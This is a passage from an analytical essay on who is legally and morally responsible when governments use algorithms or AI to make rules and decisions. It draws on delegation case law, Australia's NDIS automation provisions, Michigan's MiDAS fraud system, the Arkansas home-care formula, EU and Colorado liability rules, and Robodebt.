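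Private parties may still give advice. In 1940 the Court upheld a later coal law under which producers proposed prices and a federal commission approved or changed them. The Court took the same approach in *Consumers' Research*. A private company, the Universal Service Administrative Company, manages the FCC's fund and supplies the projections used to set the quarterly rate. The Court found no unlawful delegation because, in phrases Gibson Dunn quotes from the ruling, the company made "recommendations" and the FCC kept the "decision-making power".

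The challengers had complained that the FCC was a rubber stamp. Under its own rules, the company's projections take effect if the FCC does nothing for 14 days. The Court still found that the FCC had the final say. An agency that nearly always accepts an AI system's proposals could therefore pass the constitutional test as long as it remains free to refuse them. A court's approval would be weak evidence that anyone had read the proposals carefully.

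An agency also needs permission to pass its power to another public body. *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004) concerned an FCC order that let state regulators decide which parts of the phone network the established companies had to share with competitors. A federal appeals court held that an agency may delegate to its own subordinates unless Congress has indicated otherwise, but that it needs positive evidence of Congress's permission to delegate to outsiders. Outsiders may collect facts and give advice, but if they make the decision, the public can lose track of who is accountable for it.

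### Whether an algorithm can pass these tests

An AI system is neither a subordinate nor an outside regulator, but *Regulating by Robot* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2017) argues that American agencies can still lawfully use machine learning, both to decide individual cases and to help make rules. The rulemaking systems it considers would simulate how people and companies would respond to many possible rules and pick the one that best meets a stated goal.

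Taking the tests in order, Coglianese and Lehr argue that a machine-learning system can't run without a goal written in mathematics, which is more exact than most instructions that Congress gives to human officials. They add that an algorithm has no financial stake in the rule, so it lacks the self-interest of the coal producers that troubled the Court in *Carter Coal*. On subdelegation, they compare an algorithm to a measuring instrument such as a thermometer, which an agency can rely on without giving up its power. Officials still choose the algorithm's goal and decide how to use its output, and they can switch it off.

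The point about mathematical goals is weaker than it looks because the intelligible principle has to come from Congress. In *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001), the Supreme Court held that an agency can't fix an overly vague statute by adopting its own limits, so a precise formula written by the agency's programmers wouldn't fix it either. If Congress has named several goals, someone has to decide how much of one to give up for another, as the AI Economist's developers did. If a vendor makes that choice for an agency and no official reviews it, the vendor has made policy.

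Language models create a further difficulty that Coglianese and Lehr could hardly have addressed in 2017. An official who asks a chatbot to draft a regulation, as staff at the US Department of Transportation have done, gives it instructions in ordinary English. No formula defines a good draft, and the result depends partly on how a private company trained the model. That company has business interests, even though the model itself has none. Those interests alone don't make this an unlawful private delegation like the one in *Carter Coal*. An inquiry would need evidence that they affected the rule and that officials had given up the final decision.

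The comparison with a thermometer works when a question has a correct answer, such as how many families earn less than $20,000. The question of which tax schedule to adopt has no correct answer, so an official who treats a proposed schedule like a thermometer reading has let the system make the choice.

The "black box" problem also remains, as Jobberns and Guihot (2024) point out in *Digital Governance and Neoliberalism*, quoting Coglianese and Lehr's own acknowledgement that machine-learning results often "cannot support causal explanations" of the kind governments traditionally give. An agency can partly address this by explaining the goal, the data and the tests, and by showing what happened under alternative rules. On balance, Coglianese and Lehr make a good case for systems that compare options against goals set by officials, but a much weaker one for systems that also supply the goals.

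### Whose decision is it?

British law often avoids the question of delegation by treating a civil servant's decision as the minister's own. The principle comes from *Carltona v. Commissioners of Works* (1943), in which a food company objected that an official had requisitioned its factory during the war without the minister personally considering the matter. The Court of Appeal replied that no minister could personally attend to everything a department does. The official had acted as the minister, and the minister answered to Parliament for the result.

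This reasoning depends on a department whose staff the minister can direct and discipline. It doesn't extend easily to a contractor, or to a model that a company in another country can change overnight. Parliament can fill the gap by statute, as it did in the Social Security Act 1998, which allows a computer to make certain benefit decisions if an official is responsible for its operation.

Without a law of this kind, it may be unclear whether there was a decision at all. In *Pintarich v. Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian tax official entered details into a computer system, which produced a letter from a template. The letter told a taxpayer that he could clear his debt, including interest, by paying about A$839,000. He paid, but the tax office then said that nobody had decided to waive the rest of the interest. The Federal Court agreed by two judges to one. The majority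 held that a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion in their mind as well as communicate it, and that no one had reached the conclusion stated in the letter. The dissenting judge thought the law had to adapt because computers increasingly produce decisions without any such mental process.

The majority's approach cost this taxpayer money, and it could also hurt people who receive a harmful letter, because they may have nothing to appeal against if the letter is not a decision. Many Australian statutes prevent this by treating a computer's decision as an official's. Jobberns and Guihot found 35 statutes that let computers make decisions. Most do so through a short section that lets an official arrange for a computer to decide and deems the official to have made the decision. Parliament added the social security version in 2001, in a bill with many unrelated changes. Most such provisions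 passed with little or no debate.

Deeming gives the injured person a decision to challenge and an official to name. It doesn't mean the official knew about the decision or could have prevented it, so it is better at settling who is legally responsible than who is to blame.

Italy's Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, came closer to the problem of machine-designed rules. After a school reform in 2015, the education ministry used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts. Some teachers were sent far from home and could not find out why places they had wanted went to lower-ranked colleagues. In April 2019 the court held that the algorithm was itself an administrative rule in mathematical form. It therefore had to meet the same standards as other administrative rules, including openness and reasonableness, and judges had to be able to examine it fully.

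In further rulings that December, the court held that the decision remained the authority's own and required that a person be able to check the algorithm's result and, if necessary, reject it. Suppliers could not keep the software's workings secret for commercial reasons, since they had agreed to its use in exercising public power. On this approach, a ministry has to defend the rule inside the software, and can't defend a bad assignment by saying that the software produced it.

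### Australia's disability insurance law

In 2026 Australia went further and expressly allowed computers to make decisions that involve discretion. The provisions on automation were a small part of a long bill, which the government proposed mainly to slow the growth in costs of the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS). The scheme funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. It had 774,456 participants in March, according to the Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 65, 2025-26* (2026).

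The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) describes these provisions as they stood after the House of Representatives amended them in July. The chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme may authorise a computer program to make decisions under specified sections. These can include decisions that require discretion, an evaluative judgement or a "state of mind", such as being satisfied that a claim meets the rules.

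For decisions of this kind, the chief executive must first write a standard operating procedure in the form of a decision tree. It lists the circumstances in which the answer is always yes and those in which it is always no, and sends any other case to a person. Every circumstance must be objective enough for a program to detect. For example, the procedure could approve a claim for equipment if the equipment costs less than a set amount, appears on an approved list and fits the person's existing plan.

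The bill listed four sections for automation, which deal with grouping supports, paying claims and limiting prices. The agency processes more than 660,000 claims a day and says it could not process them by hand. The minister can add other sections through an instrument that Parliament may disallow.

On paper, this arrangement answers all four delegation questions. A statute permits it, the program operates under the chief executive's oversight, the decision tree limits the program, and the chief executive can replace a wrong decision with a better one. The program's action counts as the chief executive's "for all purposes". The chief executive may not delegate any of these powers, including the power to approve the decision tree. If an AI system drafted the tree, the chief executive would still have to answer for it.

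In *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) called the express permission to automate discretion unprecedented in Australian law, as far as they knew. Older provisions may already go nearly as far, since Jobberns and Guihot read them as covering discretionary decisions too, and they lack the decision tree and most of the other safeguards. The new element was the government's openness about what it wanted to automate.

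Brennan and colleagues made stronger criticisms. They pointed out that the minister could in theory extend automation to every decision under the scheme. To add a decision that involves discretion, the minister need only be satisfied that doing so is "appropriate". They also objected that only the chief executive, and not the staff who spotted an error, could use the new power to replace a wrong automated decision, and that nothing obliged the chief executive to consider a request. The chief executive would be legally responsible for hundreds of thousands of decisions a day but could look at very few of them.

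They also feared that people would lose the right to an internal review, because the law normally stops officials from reviewing decisions they helped to make. The memorandum cites one clause that exempts the chief executive from this restriction and another that preserves existing rights of review. Brennan and colleagues would have allowed automated discretion only where it clearly benefits the person affected. The equipment example would meet that standard, but the government also expects programs to reject claims, for instance when a payment would exceed the limit in someone's plan.

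The House responded to some of the concerns by requiring the agency to publish each proposed procedure seven days before the chief executive adopts it. It also added an independent review in 2029, as the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) explains. SBS reported that the Senate passed the bill in August by 28 votes to 12, after the government announced 63 late changes. The department's summary of the Senate's amendments, *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), lists none on automation. Senator David Pocock still found the automation provisions unacceptable, according to abilityNEWS's *The end of the NDIS*. The government has meanwhile moved towards regulating automated decisions more generally, as iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*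 reports.

A part of the bill that drew less attention bears more directly on machine-designed rules. It lets the minister's rules incorporate a document that the agency updates, such as a list of prices, so the agency can change the rule by changing the document. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing recognises in the memorandum that this might amount to passing on the minister's law-making power, and the bill expressly authorises it. The minister must have the document published, but it does not count as a legislative instrument, so Parliament cannot disallow it. If the agency used an AI system to produce next year's list and the list caused harm, a challenge based on delegation would probably fail. An inquiry would have to ask who at the agency approved the update and what that person checked.

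### What a defect in delegation changes

If a body had no right to pass its power on, a court can set the result aside, as the court in *U.S. Telecom* did with the FCC's handover to state regulators. The consequences can come decades later. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from detention in Northern Ireland in the 1970s, because a junior minister had made the order detaining him when the law required the Secretary of State to consider it personally. The court didn't have to decide whether there had been good reasons to detain him.

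An inquiry can't determine from a ruling on delegation who is to blame for a harmful rule. Suppose a court cancels the housing points because the minister had no power to let the company set them. The company may have done exactly what its contract required, and the minister may have relied on careful but mistaken legal advice. Families may have lost their places because of wrong data that a lawful process would also have used. Cancelling the points also doesn't by itself compensate anyone for the months they spent in unsuitable housing.

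Some legislatures limit even the power to cancel. Under the NDIS bill, the chief executive must take all reasonable steps to ensure that a program makes only decisions the chief executive could validly make. If the chief executive neglects this duty, the program's decisions are not invalid for that reason alone. The government understandably wanted to avoid casting doubt on thousands of payments a day, since many participants depend on them. People can still ask a court to review a decision on other grounds.

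A lawful delegation does not clear anyone of responsibility either. When Robodebt began, the law had allowed computers to make social security decisions for more than a decade, but that permission did not make the averaging method lawful or excuse the people who chose it.

Evidence about delegation can still help assign blame. A memo warning the minister that only the department could set the points would show that the minister knowingly took a legal risk. A contract that forbade officials to alter the company's results would show who gave away the final decision and when. If the company had told the department that its results were only suggestions, and officials adopted them without reading them, the officials would be mainly at fault. Whether a later referendum could cure the defect is a separate constitutional question that would not change what the minister, the officials or the company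 had known.

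## Judging the developers

Suppose the housing minister had clear legal power to set the points, but an inquiry finds that the company's system ranked families with sick children too low. The company will probably reply that it built what the minister ordered. That reply is much stronger if officials dictated the weights than if the company chose them, so the inquiry has to establish how much of the design the company controlled. It must also find out whether the company could foresee how the minister would use the points, what it knew about the system's limits and what it told the minister about them.

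A developer should be treated as knowing whatever a competent developer would have found by testing. Otherwise a company that never checked how its system treats sick children would be better off than one that checked and found a problem. Disclosure can move responsibility to the buyer, but only if it is specific. A licence agreement saying that results may vary is too general to warn a minister about sick children. If the developer discloses that the training data included very few of them, a minister who ignores that warning is responsible for the decision.

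The maker of a general model, such as Google, whose Gemini model the US Department of Transportation used, controls the training and can see the same mistakes recurring across thousands of customers. It usually knows nothing about the particular statute an official is working on, so it would rarely be to blame for one missing exemption in one regulation. It should answer for hiding known faults, for changing the model without telling customers who depend on it, and for advertising the model for work it does badly.

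A vendor that adapts a system for an agency knows who will use it and for what. It often handles the agency's data and can ask hard questions before the rule takes effect, so it usually bears more responsibility than the model's maker. An academic team that publishes a formula with a warning, as Koster and colleagues did, bears little responsibility if a government ignores the warning. But once the team licenses the formula to an agency, it knows how the formula will be used and can attach conditions.

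### How Michigan's computer found fraud

American courts examined vendors' responsibility at length after Michigan's unemployment agency accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. After the 2008 crisis, the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to the University of Michigan (2024). It hired CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm, to help plan a new computer system and manage the project, and FAST Enterprises, a software company, to build the system. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, as the new system was called, began handling claims in October 2013.

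MiDAS applied human-written rules called logic trees, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. When an employer's wage records did not match a person's claim, MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire. People had 10 days to answer if they had chosen electronic notices and 14 if they used paper. MiDAS had no way to determine intent, but it treated a failure to answer as proof of intentional fraud. It also found fraud when people ticked certain multiple-choice answers, even if they said that they had not meant to give false information.

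The wage comparison was unreliable because MiDAS could spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly over every week of the quarter. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job and claims benefits for the other eight. Averaging gives her $500 in each of the 13 weeks, so she appears to have hidden income in the eight weeks when she earned nothing. One claimant, Khadija Cole, received a notice saying she had earned $733.45 every week for three months.

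After a finding of fraud, the agency demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. People had 30 days to appeal. If they did not, MiDAS moved to seize their tax refunds, and the agency could then take part of their wages. Patti Jo Cahoo, whose name is on the lawsuit, had stopped receiving benefits in 2013. In May 2014 the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account and emailed her to check it. She did not respond, and a year later the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty.

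The error rate usually quoted for MiDAS, 93%, comes from an early review of some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The agency later reviewed all 62,784 fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 that nobody had appealed. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had decided alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator, according to the State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). In total, it reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%. Staff could apply the same logic trees as the computer, which may explain why so many findings were wrong even when a person had looked at them.

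In most of the reversed cases, people had received too much money but had not intended to commit fraud. The worst defect was therefore inferring dishonesty from overpayment, which brought the heavy penalties. Averaging was another defect, and the State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that it accounted for 72% of the reversals in a batch of cases that staff had partly handled.

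The court record shows where each of the main defects came from.

| Defect | Who introduced it |
|---|---|
| Averaging wages | CSG recommended it when neither the employer nor the claimant gave usable earnings figures, and the agency adopted it |
| Treating silence as fraud | The agency wrote this into its logic trees, and CSG advised it to emphasise the policy |
| Deciding cases with no staff involved | The agency's request for bids, which CSG helped to write, required this, although CSG had separately recommended that an examiner review each decision |
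| Questionnaires that did not explain the accusation | The agency approved them and FAST built the templates, while CSG had recommended clearer wording |

CSG also advised the agency to "reverse the current Agency culture", in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought such a finding was too harsh on claimants.

### What became of the claims

In 2017, Cahoo and others sued three contractors and nineteen agency employees under the federal law that lets people sue anyone who uses state authority to violate their constitutional rights. They said the agency had taken their property without giving them a fair chance to respond. The agency employees blamed the computer system, MiDAS. The Sixth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, rejected this argument in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), observing that "MiDAS did not create itself." The trial court later gave FAST the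 same answer when it argued that MiDAS was not a "person" that anyone could sue.

FAST and CSG also argued that the agency alone had caused the harm. In 2021, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan refused to clear them without a trial. Its main test was foreseeability, under which an adviser can be responsible for someone else's decision if that decision is a natural result of the advice. The court relied on an earlier case in which a county probation department recommended that a judge send a man to Alcoholics Anonymous, whose meetings had religious content. The department could be liable even though the judge made the order, because judges normally follow such recommendations. Similarly, CSG could expect an agency that had hired it for its expertise to take its advice on averaging.

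The court found FAST's argument more persuasive, since the company may have had very little control over the agency's policies. But FAST had promised in its contract that the letter templates would meet legal requirements for delivery, and had described its product as complying with Michigan's unemployment law. Witnesses disagreed about whether its staff had helped word the questionnaires. FAST said it had followed the agency's directions in good faith. The court replied that "just following orders" has not been a respected defence since the Second World War. It said that the good-faith defence protects companies that rely on a law that later changes, and that Michigan law had already required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims.

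These rulings established only that a jury could hold the vendors responsible. No jury decided the question, because the claimants dropped the case in January 2024 after the contractors settled, according to Muyskens (2024) in *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*.

The claimants' case against the people who ran the agency ended before their case against vendors like FAST and CSG, because private companies cannot claim qualified immunity, which protects officials unless they break clearly established law. The district court dismissed the claims against three supervisors who had not shaped the policies, and in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (2023) the Sixth Circuit gave the other two qualified immunity. By then only four claimants remained, and each had received notices and a chance to appeal before losing any money. No earlier case had clearly condemned such notices, so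 the court did not decide whether they were constitutional.

A separate case established that people could seek money from the state itself. Grant Bauserman protested in time when the agency said he owed $19,910, but it took his tax refund anyway before admitting that he had done nothing wrong. In the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the seven justices held that people can claim damages when the state violates their rights under Michigan's constitution and no other adequate remedy exists. Two of the three dissenters thought that only the legislature could create such a right. The third would have kept an older test that sometimes allowed damages, but would not have allowed them here. The state later settled.

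### The Arkansas home-care formula

Arkansas pays for carers to visit disabled people who would otherwise need a nursing home. Before 2016 a nurse assessed each person and decided how many hours of help they should get. The state then merged two programmes and began allocating hours with a formula called Resource Utilization Groups, or RUGs. The federal Medicaid agency had approved the new programme on the understanding that Arkansas would use an objective tool, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*.

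The formula sets a person's weekly hours of help from their answers to a long questionnaire, which covers matters such as whether they need help eating or using the bathroom. Researchers had used data on the care people received to sort them into groups with similar needs. Much of the content of RUGs therefore came from statistical analysis, which makes it closer to a machine-designed rule than MiDAS was. It also means that nobody could tell from a person's answers alone why a small difference in them should reduce their help by several hours.

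Tech Policy Press' *Automation and the Fight for Care* reports that the formula cut hours for nearly half of the people on the programme. Those who sued said their hours fell by 43% on average. Some of the cuts were mistakes. The Markup (2020) reports that the vendor's software had failed to account properly for diabetes, and that this became known only during the lawsuit.

*What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, published by IHPI, a health policy institute at the University of Michigan, quotes Brant Fries, a professor of public health and one of the formula's designers. A lawyer for disabled people in another state had said that people must be able to understand what a machine did to them. Fries found that idea "really strange", but he sympathised with those who had lost hours in Arkansas. He said he always advises governments to let existing recipients keep their old hours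 or to adjust them gradually. He also thought explaining the formula was the job of those who put it into use.

Fries's position is partly fair. He neither chose to cut everyone's hours at once nor wrote the software that mishandled diabetes. The state and the vendor are responsible for those. But a state official can't explain a statistical grouping that its designers have never put into plain words. And if the designers considered sudden cuts dangerous enough to advise against every time, they could have made a gradual change a condition of the licence.

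The courts never ruled on how Fries, the vendor and the state should share responsibility. Seven recipients sued the state in January 2017. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against using the formula on them. In May 2018 a trial judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the state from using it at all until it had adopted the rule properly, because the state had not given the public adequate notice. The department had an emergency rule in place that same week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018).

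The state could not easily go back to letting nurses decide hours either. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* quotes an email in which a federal official told Arkansas that it "may not use nurse discretion" to allocate hours. Griffen held the department in contempt over the emergency rule, but the state's Supreme Court overturned that order in 2019, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The legal win over public notice stopped the formula for only a few days and did not test its quality.

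### Immunity, contracts and secrecy

A developer that works for the US government may have a stronger defence than FAST had. It comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies*, which the US Supreme Court decided by five votes to four in 1988. A Marine helicopter crashed off Virginia and the co-pilot, David Boyle, drowned because he could not open the escape hatch. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that a hatch that opened outwards could not open against the pressure of the water. The Court held that a contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if it can prove three things:

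1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The contractor warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The reasoning was that the government has to weigh safety against other aims when it chooses a design, and juries should not overrule that choice in lawsuits against the manufacturer. Courts have disagreed about whether the defence extends beyond military equipment. The defence also concerns federal contracts and claims under state law, so it would not have applied to the Michigan lawsuit, in which state contractors faced a federal claim.

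A developer of machine-designed rules would struggle to meet the first condition if the government had asked only for a fair benefit formula, because the developer would have filled in nearly everything that mattered. The condition would be easier to meet if officials approved the exact objective, the data and the method. The third condition requires a contractor to disclose only the dangers it knows about, so a company that avoids testing has less to disclose. An inquiry that isn't bound by the rules of a lawsuit should count avoiding tests as a fault.

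Software companies often also protect themselves by contract, disclaiming liability for errors or making the customer promise to cover their losses. Such terms can settle whether the company or its customer finally pays. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats the division of risk between a model's maker and the company that deploys it as largely a matter for their contract, since both are usually corporations that can negotiate. But a person who loses home care negotiated with neither of them. A disclaimer she never agreed to normally can't take away her claim, and it can't show that the developer behaved well.

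Contracts can also count against a developer. FAST's promises of legal compliance helped to keep it in the case, so an investigator should compare the salespeople's promises with the disclaimer.

Trade secrecy makes it harder to find the fault. In Arkansas, it took a lawsuit to expose the vendor's mistake. Italy's Council of State refused to let suppliers keep the workings of the teacher-assignment software secret. In a 2025 case about an Austrian credit check, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company claiming secrecy must show the disputed material to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the affected person may see. This is a sensible model for an inquiry, because it can examine a formula in private without revealing it to the vendor's competitors.

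### European rules for developers

The EU's AI Act divides duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. If a vendor sells a benefits agency a system that scores applicants, the vendor is the provider and the agency is the deployer. The Act classes systems that decide who can get public benefits as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks, check the training data, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Deployers must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works.

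An agency that starts using a general chatbot to score applicants may become the provider and take on the provider's duties. Makers of general models have separate duties, including giving technical information to companies that build on those models. The Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so a team like Koster and colleagues would have no duties under it until somebody put the scheme to real use.

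The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but EU bodies reached a political agreement in May to delay them, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The European Commission had proposed December 2027 as the latest start for systems of this kind. The delay matters less for an AI planner that proposes a tax schedule, because the planner assesses no individual and so probably falls outside the high-risk category. The EU Act also gives injured people no right to compensation.

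The EU's new Product Liability Directive is meant to compensate people harmed by defective products, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes the manufacturer pay for harm from a defect without the claimant having to prove negligence. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

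But the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, such as lost benefits. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that they don't use for work. If MiDAS had operated in Europe under the new rules, a worker could not have used them to recover wrongly withheld benefits. Someone who fell and broke a hip because a faulty formula had cut her care might have a claim against the software company, if she could link the fall to the defect. Claimants face another obstacle when the developer hands over only a table of tax rates. The directive treats software, but not information, as a product, and a table looks much more like information.

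Data protection law may reach some of the developers that the directive misses. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that people will repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave her only general information, citing trade secrecy, and said that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The Court was worried that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because only the bank would have to explain the decision, and it could not explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

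A vendor that sells risk scores to a benefits agency could be in the same position if officials nearly always follow the scores. It might have to explain its method and, if it broke data protection law, compensate people for financial losses too. But SCHUFA produced scores for its own business, whereas many vendors process an agency's data on the agency's instructions, which usually leaves the agency responsible. National law can also authorise automated decisions if it includes safeguards. The ruling concerns decisions about individuals, so it would cover a family's housing score but not a general tax schedule.

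### Colorado's division of fault

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027. In lawsuits over unlawful discrimination, it divides fault between the developer and the deployer according to each side's relative share, so a court has to compare their conduct. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way that the developer intended, advertised, configured or agreed to. The law also voids contracts that protect either side from paying for its own discrimination.

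Developers must also tell deployers about intended uses, known harmful uses and known limitations. If a vendor knew that its benefit score worked badly for disabled applicants and didn't tell deployers, that failure to warn would be evidence that it was partly at fault. The vendor may withhold trade secrets, but it must say that it is withholding something.

The law exempts a team that uses a system only for research and makes no important decisions about people with it. If an unrelated company changes what the system is for, the original maker no longer counts as the developer. A component maker is exempt if it did not know its component would be used in such a system. These exceptions would protect many makers of general models but not the vendor.

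The law has large gaps for machine-designed rules. It applies to technology that processes personal data to help make decisions about individuals, so it would not cover a model that proposes a tax schedule. It excludes tools that only draft or organise information for human review, and it excludes fraud prevention, which might exempt a system like MiDAS. It covers decisions about public benefits, but only if the deployer is a "person doing business in Colorado", and the text does not specify whether this includes a state agency.

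Colorado passed the law to replace a broader 2024 act, after a federal lawsuit and an executive order critical of such laws, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). The replacement no longer requires impact assessments, as Goodwin explains. Those assessments would have given investigators a dated record of which harms a company had considered.

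### "The government chose the objective"

Developers' main defence is that governments choose policies and companies carry them out. This is often right. If a legislature lawfully cuts a benefit and specifies exactly how, the company that programs the cut should not answer for it. Blaming the company would give politicians a scapegoat and encourage unelected vendors to decide which lawful policies the public may have.

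But an objective rarely determines the method. Michigan wanted to recover overpayments and catch fraud, and neither goal required averaging wages or treating an unanswered questionnaire as proof of dishonesty. The agency wrote the logic trees, so it bears most of the blame for the questionnaire rule. CSG recommended averaging and cannot blame the agency's objective for that. The defence is weaker still when an agency asks for "the best" tax schedule and the developer decides what "best" means, as the AI Economist's designers did when they multiplied equality by productivity.

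Critics of the defence reply that only the developer could have seen what was wrong. This is persuasive for the diabetes error in Arkansas, which was hidden in the vendor's software. It is less persuasive for Michigan, where the agency had its own logic trees and could see letters coming back undelivered. The court said CSG certainly knew about the problems by June 2015, when the state's auditor published a report, but by then MiDAS had been running for 20 months. The report is therefore better evidence about who let the system continue than about who should have stopped it at the start.

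The reply is probably stronger for rules that an AI proposes, because the developer runs the simulation and can look up who loses under each version, while the official may see only a finished table. A reasonable test is whether a competent official could have found the defect from what the developer supplied. A report that gives only average incomes fails this test. If the report showed on its second page that sick people would get nothing, the minister and the officials have much more to explain.

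The agency still has its own duty to the public. Sill (2026) argues in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes* that agencies should answer for their vendors' use of AI as well as their own. An injured person should be able to go first to the agency, which she can at least identify, and leave the agency to pursue the vendor.

A developer is harder to judge when it gives a warning, is overruled and keeps working. Continuing is reasonable if the warning concerned a trade-off that a minister could lawfully make, but the developer has grounds to refuse if people are about to lose money without a fair hearing. CSG had recommended human review and clearer questionnaires, and the agency adopted neither. CSG therefore bears less of the blame for the automatic decisions and the confusing forms, though it went on managing the project. Its warnings don't excuse the averaging,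 which was CSG's own idea.

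## Judging the officials who signed

CSG's advice to have an examiner review each fraud decision went to Michigan officials who could have followed it and did not. Officials who ignore a specific warning are fairly easy to judge. More often, an approving official will say that nobody warned them, or that they read the system's output and saw nothing wrong. An inquiry can check such answers with four questions:

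1. What did the official know about the defect when they signed?
2. What would they have found out by asking what a competent official asks?
3. Could they have refused, delayed or changed the rule?
4. Was their review real, meaning that it could have caught the defect?

An official bears heavy blame for signing if she knew that the housing points ranked families with sick children too low and could have sent the points back. If she didn't know, but had three weeks and a table of results that showed the problem, she was careless. If her department gave her an hour, no results and an instruction to sign, most of the blame belongs to whoever arranged that, and she risks ending up in Elish's "moral crumple zone", blamed for a failure she had little control over. It would still have been worth objecting in writing, because her superiors could not then have claimed ignorance.

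### Why people approve what a machine gives them

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, takes two forms. A person may follow a wrong output even though other evidence contradicts it, as when an official approves a benefit table despite a memo on her desk about claimants with no income. A person may also miss a problem because the system raised no alarm, as when an official overlooks a missing exemption because the drafting tool reported no errors.

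The bias tends to be worse when the system is usually right and the reviewer is busy. It also gets worse when disagreeing takes more work than agreeing, for example if an official can accept a draft with one click but must write two pages to reject it. Having a person in the process is therefore weak evidence that anyone checked the system's output. In Michigan, for example, investigators had also handled thousands of the wrong fraud findings.

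Automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too much, is a partial excuse for the person doing the checking, since most people are prone to it, but not for the manager who designed the check, since a competent manager plans for such a well-known tendency. An inquiry should also confirm that the bias occurred, because officials can find it comfortable to admit to. It would have been a poor description of what senior officials did in Australia's Robodebt scheme.

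### How Robodebt worked

Australia pays unemployment and similar benefits every fortnight and reduces them according to what a person earns in that fortnight. But the tax office gave the benefits agency income figures for a whole year. Robodebt divided the year's income by 26, compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight, and treated any excess as income they had probably hidden.

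Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, A$26,000 in all, then loses her job and claims benefits for the rest of the year. To keep the sums simple, suppose the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights without work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
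| Benefit paid | None claimed | A$550 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | A$100 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$450 |

She reported her income truthfully and received the right amount, but she now appears to owe 13 × A$450, or A$5,850. Averaging gives the right answer only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. It can also hide cheating, because it spreads income earned while on benefits over months when the person claimed nothing.

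The mismatch would have been a reasonable cause for staff to look at her file. The department had used mismatches that way for years, finding about 300,000 annually and investigating the 20,000 or so that looked most serious. Under Robodebt, the computer could send 20,000 notices a week, and people had to prove that they owed nothing. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so some people needed payslips more than five years old. If they could not disprove the inferred debt, the department demanded the money.

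A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reports that the Royal Commission found that averaging did not follow the method of calculation in the Social Security Act and often produced wrong results. In 2020 the government had promised to refund 470,000 debts. In August of that year, a senator read out letters from two mothers whose sons had died by suicide after receiving notices.

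### Who knew, and who kept quiet

The Department of Human Services paid benefits and devised the scheme, while the Department of Social Services handled welfare policy and law. In 2014, Social Services had legal advice that using averaged income to calculate entitlements might be inconsistent with the legislation. The people proposing the scheme therefore had a serious warning before any minister approved it.

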